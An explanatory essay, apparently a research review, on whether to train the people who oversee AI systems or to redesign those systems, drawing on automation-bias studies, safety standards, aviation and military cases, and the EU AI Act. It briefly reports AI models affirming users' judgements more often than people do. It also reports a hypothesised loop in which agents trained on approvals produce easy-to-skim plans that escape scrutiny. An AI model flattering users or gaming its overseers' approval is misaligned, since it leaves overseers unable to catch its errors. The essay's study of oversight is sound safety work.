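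Individual engineers already knew of other weaknesses, but nobody had kept a list of them until the training materials required one. For example, the AI might mark one half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, which no pathologist would do.

The finished materials suggested that pathologists who were unsure whether a cancer was grade 1 or grade 2 should consider the AI's grade carefully if it was grade 1. This was because general pathologists tend to give some grade 1 cancers the more serious grade 2, and the AI was better at telling the two apart. Pathologists found this advice especially useful.

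Twenty pathologists then graded samples with and without the AI over eight weeks, and received a short summary of the materials each week. Of the 17 who completed a survey afterwards, 9 mentioned this advice. With the AI's help, those 9 were right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the other 8. Without the AI, the two groups scored 71% and 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Cai and colleagues made this comparison after the fact and don't claim that remembering the advice caused the better results. Pathologists who paid more attention to the AI may have been more likely to remember the advice.

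The advice concerns when to accept the AI's answer, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well pathologists caught its mistakes. Almost half of them didn't mention the most useful lesson despite weekly reminders, which shows how quickly people can forget a lesson. Some pathologists bookmarked the summary in their browser, and the team suggests building such refreshers into the daily work, which would turn part of the training into a redesign.

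## Should redesign come before training?

The experiments do not show whether training or redesign works better. Safety engineers' general rule for dangerous machines, however, is to change the design first and use training only for the danger that remains.

### The hierarchy of controls

Engineers call this rule the hierarchy of controls. *MIL-STD-882E*, a US Department of Defense safety standard, lists five levels in decreasing order of effectiveness. The last column applies each level to an AI coding agent that might delete a company's customer database.

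| Level | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose a design without the hazard | The agent has no access to the live database |
| 2 | Change the design so that an accident is less likely or less severe | The company can restore deleted data for 30 days |
| 3 | Add a feature or device that interrupts the accident | Software blocks deletion commands |
| 4 | Add a device that warns people | An alert appears when the agent is about to delete data |
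| 5 | Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Programmers take a course on dangerous commands |

Under the standard, engineers should avoid relying on level 5 alone if an accident could kill or permanently disable someone, or cost $1 million or more. They can't use training or warnings as grounds for classifying a hazard as eliminated. The standard dates from 2012, and the US Air Force still uses this order in a later revision.

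Redesigns can fall on any of the five levels. Most redesigns in the experiments were explanations, confidence scores and prompts, which don't remove an AI's error or stop it from doing harm. They help only if the overseer notices them and responds correctly. An AI critic that flags only suspicious outputs resembles a warning device, which is on level 4. A label such as "Verify" beside every output is more like a sign, which is on level 5 with training. The hierarchy gives no reason to prefer that label to training, and training did better in Skitka's flight simulation.

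AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence*, a guide for people who buy defence equipment, lists human error as a weakness of both warnings and training, and staff turnover as a further weakness of training. If an employer trains all its overseers once, and a random fifth of the team leaves and is replaced each year, about half the team will be untrained after three years.

The hierarchy is a rule of thumb, and the standard gives no figures for how much better one level is than the next. A poor measure at a high level can reduce risk less than a good one at a low level. For example, software that blocks only one dangerous command in ten would protect the database less than a course that taught programmers to catch half of them.

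### Person and system approaches

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, made a similar argument about medicine in *Human error* (2000), which contrasts two ways of explaining mistakes. The person approach blames forgetfulness, inattention or carelessness, and responds with posters, new procedures, discipline and retraining. The system approach assumes that people will make mistakes, so it changes their working conditions and builds defences against the consequences.

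Reason prefers the system approach, partly because the best people often make the worst mistakes and partly because the same circumstances tend to lead different people to make the same mistakes. Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment supports the second point. Only 6 of the 48 participants said unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and carelessness is unlikely to explain why the others did not.

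Reason still sees a role for training. He admires "high reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with few accidents. They train their staff to recognise errors and recover from them, rehearse familiar failures, and try to imagine new ones. They also depend on people to adapt to unexpected events. Differences between people can therefore make work safer, although the argument for design treats them as a weakness.

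A drill with planted errors fits the person approach if a manager uses it to shame whoever missed an error, and the system approach if the manager uses it to find the errors that the whole team misses and then changes the screen or the AI.

### When design removes the danger

The argument for putting design first has four premises: a design change applies to every case, the effects of training fade, people vary, and design can remove a hazard while training only helps people cope with it.

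A design change applies to every case if it needs nobody's attention. An agent without access to a database can't delete it, however tired the overseer is. But prompts and alerts need attention, and people respond to them less the more they see. Because a design applies to every case, a bad one can also be more dangerous than bad training. A misleading screen endangers patients in every hospital that uses it, not just those of one badly trained radiologist.

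A narrow restriction prevents only the hazards its designer foresees. Software that blocks deletion commands won't help if the agent overwrites every customer record with a blank one. Broad restrictions are safer because they also cover dangers that nobody has thought of. An agent that can't change the database at all can't delete or overwrite the records, but it also can't correct a wrong address, which may be the job the company bought it for.

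It is usually easier to remove the hazard from an AI's actions than from its advice. A developer can limit which files an agent may change, but can't build a diagnostic AI that never misreads a scan. The only sure way to eliminate its wrong advice is to stop using it, and that has its own drawbacks. In Skitka's companion experiment, students without the automated aid missed far fewer of the events it failed to announce, but did worse overall.

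### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows that relying on people to deal with a design hazard can be dangerous. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. A false high reading from either of two sensors was enough to activate it.

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake and rated the hazard as "major", two categories below "catastrophic". The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US agency that investigates air accidents, explains that this rating assumed pilots would promptly recognise the problem and correctly follow a known procedure. That procedure included switching off the motor that adjusts the tail. Federal guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions.

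Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the tail and not the sensor fault that could cause it. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Three crews faced this combination:

| Flight | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first crash | Switched off the motor, switched it on again, and switched it off for good when the problem returned | Landed safely |
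| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Pulled the nose back up again and again as MCAS pushed it down more than 20 times in six minutes | 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Apparently switched off the motor with the nose still trimmed down, and later switched it on again | 157 people died |

The crews' different responses support the premise that people vary and show why a safety assessment shouldn't depend on everyone choosing the right response under pressure.

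After the first crash, the US aviation regulator expanded the written procedure to tell pilots to switch off the motor and leave it off. The second aircraft crashed four months later. The new instructions may have helped other crews, but they were not enough to make the design safe. Better training might have helped too, since Boeing had not explained the new software well to pilots, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

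The NTSB recommended changes to design, procedures and training wherever pilots might not respond as manufacturers assumed. It also recommended better methods for testing those assumptions.

AI developers make a similar assumption when they describe human review as the safeguard against an agent's mistakes. To test it, they should reproduce everything that would accompany a real mistake. If an agent breaks a payment system, for example, the overseer might see a confidently worded summary, a list of passed tests, and 30 other requests waiting for approval. A test that shows only the faulty line of code would leave out these conditions, as Boeing did.

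### What training can add

Trained people can sometimes handle a fault that the designer never considered. They can also maintain skills that automation would otherwise weaken.

Kahn and colleagues discuss the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus. Ice made the speed readings inconsistent, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. Airbus's automation normally prevents stalls, so the pilots had little experience of them. Some critics concluded that Airbus had protected its pilots so well that they were losing their skills. Kahn and colleagues also blame the design, because the pilots faced so many alerts that they struggled to understand what was happening.

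Overseers of AI may therefore need two kinds of training. One teaches them about the AI's mistakes, and the other keeps them good at the work itself. Drills on particular mistakes seem to transfer poorly to others, but a radiologist who reads scans well has some chance of catching any misreading, including one nobody has seen before. In the mammography and aneurysm studies, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI advice better, though a few years of practice with an AI may not produce the same skill as a career without one.

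Whether overseers can use their training depends on the time, feedback and authority they have in the job:

- **Time.** In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers spent almost twice as long on tasks where they recognised the defect as on those where they missed it. Teaching careful checking would achieve little if the employer's quota left no time for it.
- **Feedback.** Overseers can't correct their habits if they never learn which outputs were wrong.
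- **Authority.** Gaube and colleagues warn that some organisations make overseers responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. A nurse who has learned to recognise a bad recommendation can't protect the patient if only a doctor can override it.

An employer may therefore have to redesign the job before training can work.

### How long training lasts

The premise that training fades has little direct support in research on AI oversight, because most experiments tested people within hours or days of training. In Sauer and colleagues' process-control experiment, people still seemed to act on their training a week later, though some seemed to have learned to trust the aid's diagnoses too much.

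Phishing research covers longer periods. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently employees had completed their yearly security course and whether they fell for a simulated phishing email. Either the benefit lasted all year or the course had very little benefit to begin with. The second seems more likely, since the other phishing training in the study had only a small effect.

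Poor training may therefore be a bigger problem than forgetting. A refresher course can restore a lost skill, but repeating a course that never worked won't help. Redesign has no proven advantage here either, because most experiments on new screens were just as short.

### Whether using AI erodes skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more work a machine takes over, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this is now happening to people who oversee AI. It cites research linking AI use to weaker critical thinking, lower vigilance and loss of skill. In one cited study, people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced connectivity between brain regions.

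The essay result is weak evidence that people lose the ability to catch errors. Someone who lets a chatbot write their essay does less of the work, so their brain activity might differ even if their writing ability stays the same. To measure loss of skill, researchers would need to test how well people work without AI before and after months of using it, and compare them with similar people who never used it.

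People can also do worse without an AI for reasons other than lost skill. In Vicente and Matute's third tissue experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning made more errors after it was switched off than people who had never had it. The task was new to everyone, so the AI users had probably learned the AI's mistakes rather than lost a skill.

If skill loss is a danger, a developer can't fix it by explaining each output better. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. This could take little time. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 scans a year, and AI saves one minute on each. Reading one scan in 20 without it would take about four extra hours a year. The radiologist could look at the AI's reading afterwards, so those patients would still benefit from it.

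### Patriot and AEGIS

Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems to show how much depends on the organisation that uses a machine. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS both track aircraft and missiles and can fire automatically unless a person stops them.

The Army preferred to use Patriot in automatic mode because missiles leave little time to decide. Critics said the Army trained operators with rote drills instead of practice in judgement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, which killed three people. In some of them, the system was not in automatic mode and a person approved the wrong target. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is effectively automatic.

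The Navy gave people a larger role. Several sailors work on identifying each aircraft, even when AEGIS could do it alone. A 1991 training manual warned that the identification equipment might be faulty. But in 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an AEGIS ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported it as military and descending.

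Training can make oversight worse. The Army's drills rewarded quick reactions, and its operators learned to trust the machine. More of the same training would probably have made them faster at approving wrong targets.

This comparison can't show whether the Army's or the Navy's approach is safer. The two services differed in staffing and rules as well as training, faced different threats, and had very few accidents to compare. The Navy's 1991 manual came out after the *Vincennes* disaster, so we can't infer from it what that crew had learned. But the disaster shows that people can cause great harm by disregarding a machine that is right, so an overseer's false-alarm rate matters as well as their hit rate.

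### Who gains from easy acceptance

The company that controls an AI's design may not want overseers to doubt the AI. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did. Users preferred and trusted the models that agreed with them, and were more likely to use them again. A company that chooses designs by customer satisfaction could therefore end up with one that discourages checking.

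Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could get worse. A developer might treat each approval as a sign that the agent did well and train the agent to earn more. Tired overseers approve plans that are easy to skim, so the agent would produce more of them, and overseers would find even less to question. The researchers present this feedback loop as a possibility and have not shown that it is happening. Wen and colleagues' disputed experiment on training for approval gives some reason to take it seriously.

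These incentives weaken the case for leaving redesign to developers, but they don't make training the better remedy, because employers decide on the training and may also prefer fast approvals to careful ones. A developer that could lose many customers or face lawsuits after a serious accident might even be more motivated than an employer to expose errors.

### How EU law divides the work

The EU's AI Act gives duties to both the developers of AI systems and the organisations that use them. Under Article 14, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 4 covers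 AI literacy among the staff of both.

The Act also contains a version of the hierarchy of controls. Article 9, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires developers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. They must then add controls for risks they can't eliminate, and provide information and, where appropriate, training.

Most of this, however, is not yet binding as of December 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* describes the change to the AI literacy rules.

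| Provision | Who has the duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, design for oversight | Developers of high-risk systems | Starts on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law |
| Article 26, competent and trained overseers | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Same dates |
| Article 4, AI literacy | Developers and organisations that use AI | In force, but they must only promote AI knowledge and no longer have to ensure a particular level |

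The Act therefore puts design first in principle, but the only one of these three duties that applies now is general education in AI literacy. In experiments, short, general lessons about AI had small and inconsistent effects. Until the design duty takes effect, a hospital that wants reliable oversight will have to ask for a suitable design in its contract with the developer.

Banks criticises Article 14 for focusing on the relationship between one AI system and one overseer. She argues that professionals also need to learn from each other and work with developers. For example, a doctor who is unsure about a diagnosis might normally ask a colleague, but may not bother if an AI gives a confident answer. Regular meetings to discuss doubtful cases, which are neither AI redesign nor individual training, could help.

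### Agents that rarely fail

The argument for design becomes stronger when an AI agent makes few errors, writes fluently, and does work that its overseer couldn't do.

Rare errors give overseers little practice. Someone who reviews 200 actions a day, 250 days a year, reviews 50,000 actions. If one in 10,000 is wrong, they will encounter about five errors a year and may miss some of them. Planted errors could provide more practice, but restricting what the agent can do protects people even when the overseer's attention lapses.

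Fluent writing hides signs that could help people find errors. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a fluent style or citations as evidence of accuracy, and experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan. Teaching overseers to distrust fluent writing won't help them tell wrong outputs from correct ones if both are equally fluent. A better remedy is to compare the agent's summary with the log of its actions and show the overseer any differences.

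When the work is beyond the overseer's skill, a short course can't make up for years of missing expertise. A biologist who asks an agent to write control software for a laboratory robot may be unable to judge the code. They can still check whether the robot moves correctly in a test with water, and an engineer can limit its speed so that a mistake does little damage. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight may sometimes be humanly impossible. The options then are to restrict the AI, find a more expert overseer, or not use the AI.

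The military standard takes weak oversight into account in a useful way, by requiring more thorough development work when people or independent safety devices have less chance to intervene. If software can cause a fatal accident before anyone can safely stop it, its developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If a person has to complete each command and there are redundant safeguards, developers can skip analysing the code.

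AI developers could apply the same principle using overseers' measured performance. In Anthropic's experiment, about 86% of paid testers failed to reject a clearly dangerous command. If professional overseers did as badly in realistic conditions, developers should test the agent as thoroughly as one that acts without human approval.

### A proposal to use both

Mitchell and colleagues argue that neither developers nor employers can make oversight of agents reliable alone. Their proposals include the following:

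| Type of measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The overseer records a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Choice of decisions to review | The agent presents related changes together |
| Monitoring | The employer tracks whether reviews are getting shorter while approvals stay high |
| Training | Overseers practise the task without AI and learn to recognise their own fatigue |
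| Scheduling | Overseers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Job design | The person who approves an output doesn't benefit from its approval |

They also suggest planting errors in an agent's output and giving overseers a break, a change of task or more training when they miss one. Breaks and job design have an advantage over training and better displays because they don't rely on overseers noticing that they're tired. But monitoring can easily turn into surveillance. If an employer uses approval rates to judge staff, overseers might reject a few sound outputs just to look attentive.

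The position paper doesn't test these measures together. Their combined benefit may be smaller than the sum of their separate benefits, as it was when Mozannar and colleagues gave people both onboarding and on-screen rules.

A filter and a trained overseer work better together when they miss different errors. Reason compares safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions and a filter stops 80. If a trained overseer catches half of the remaining 20, 10 get through. But if the actions that get past the filter also tend to be hard for people to spot, the overseer might catch only 2, and 18 get through. An employer should therefore train overseers on the kinds of error that the filter misses, and update that training whenever the filter changes.
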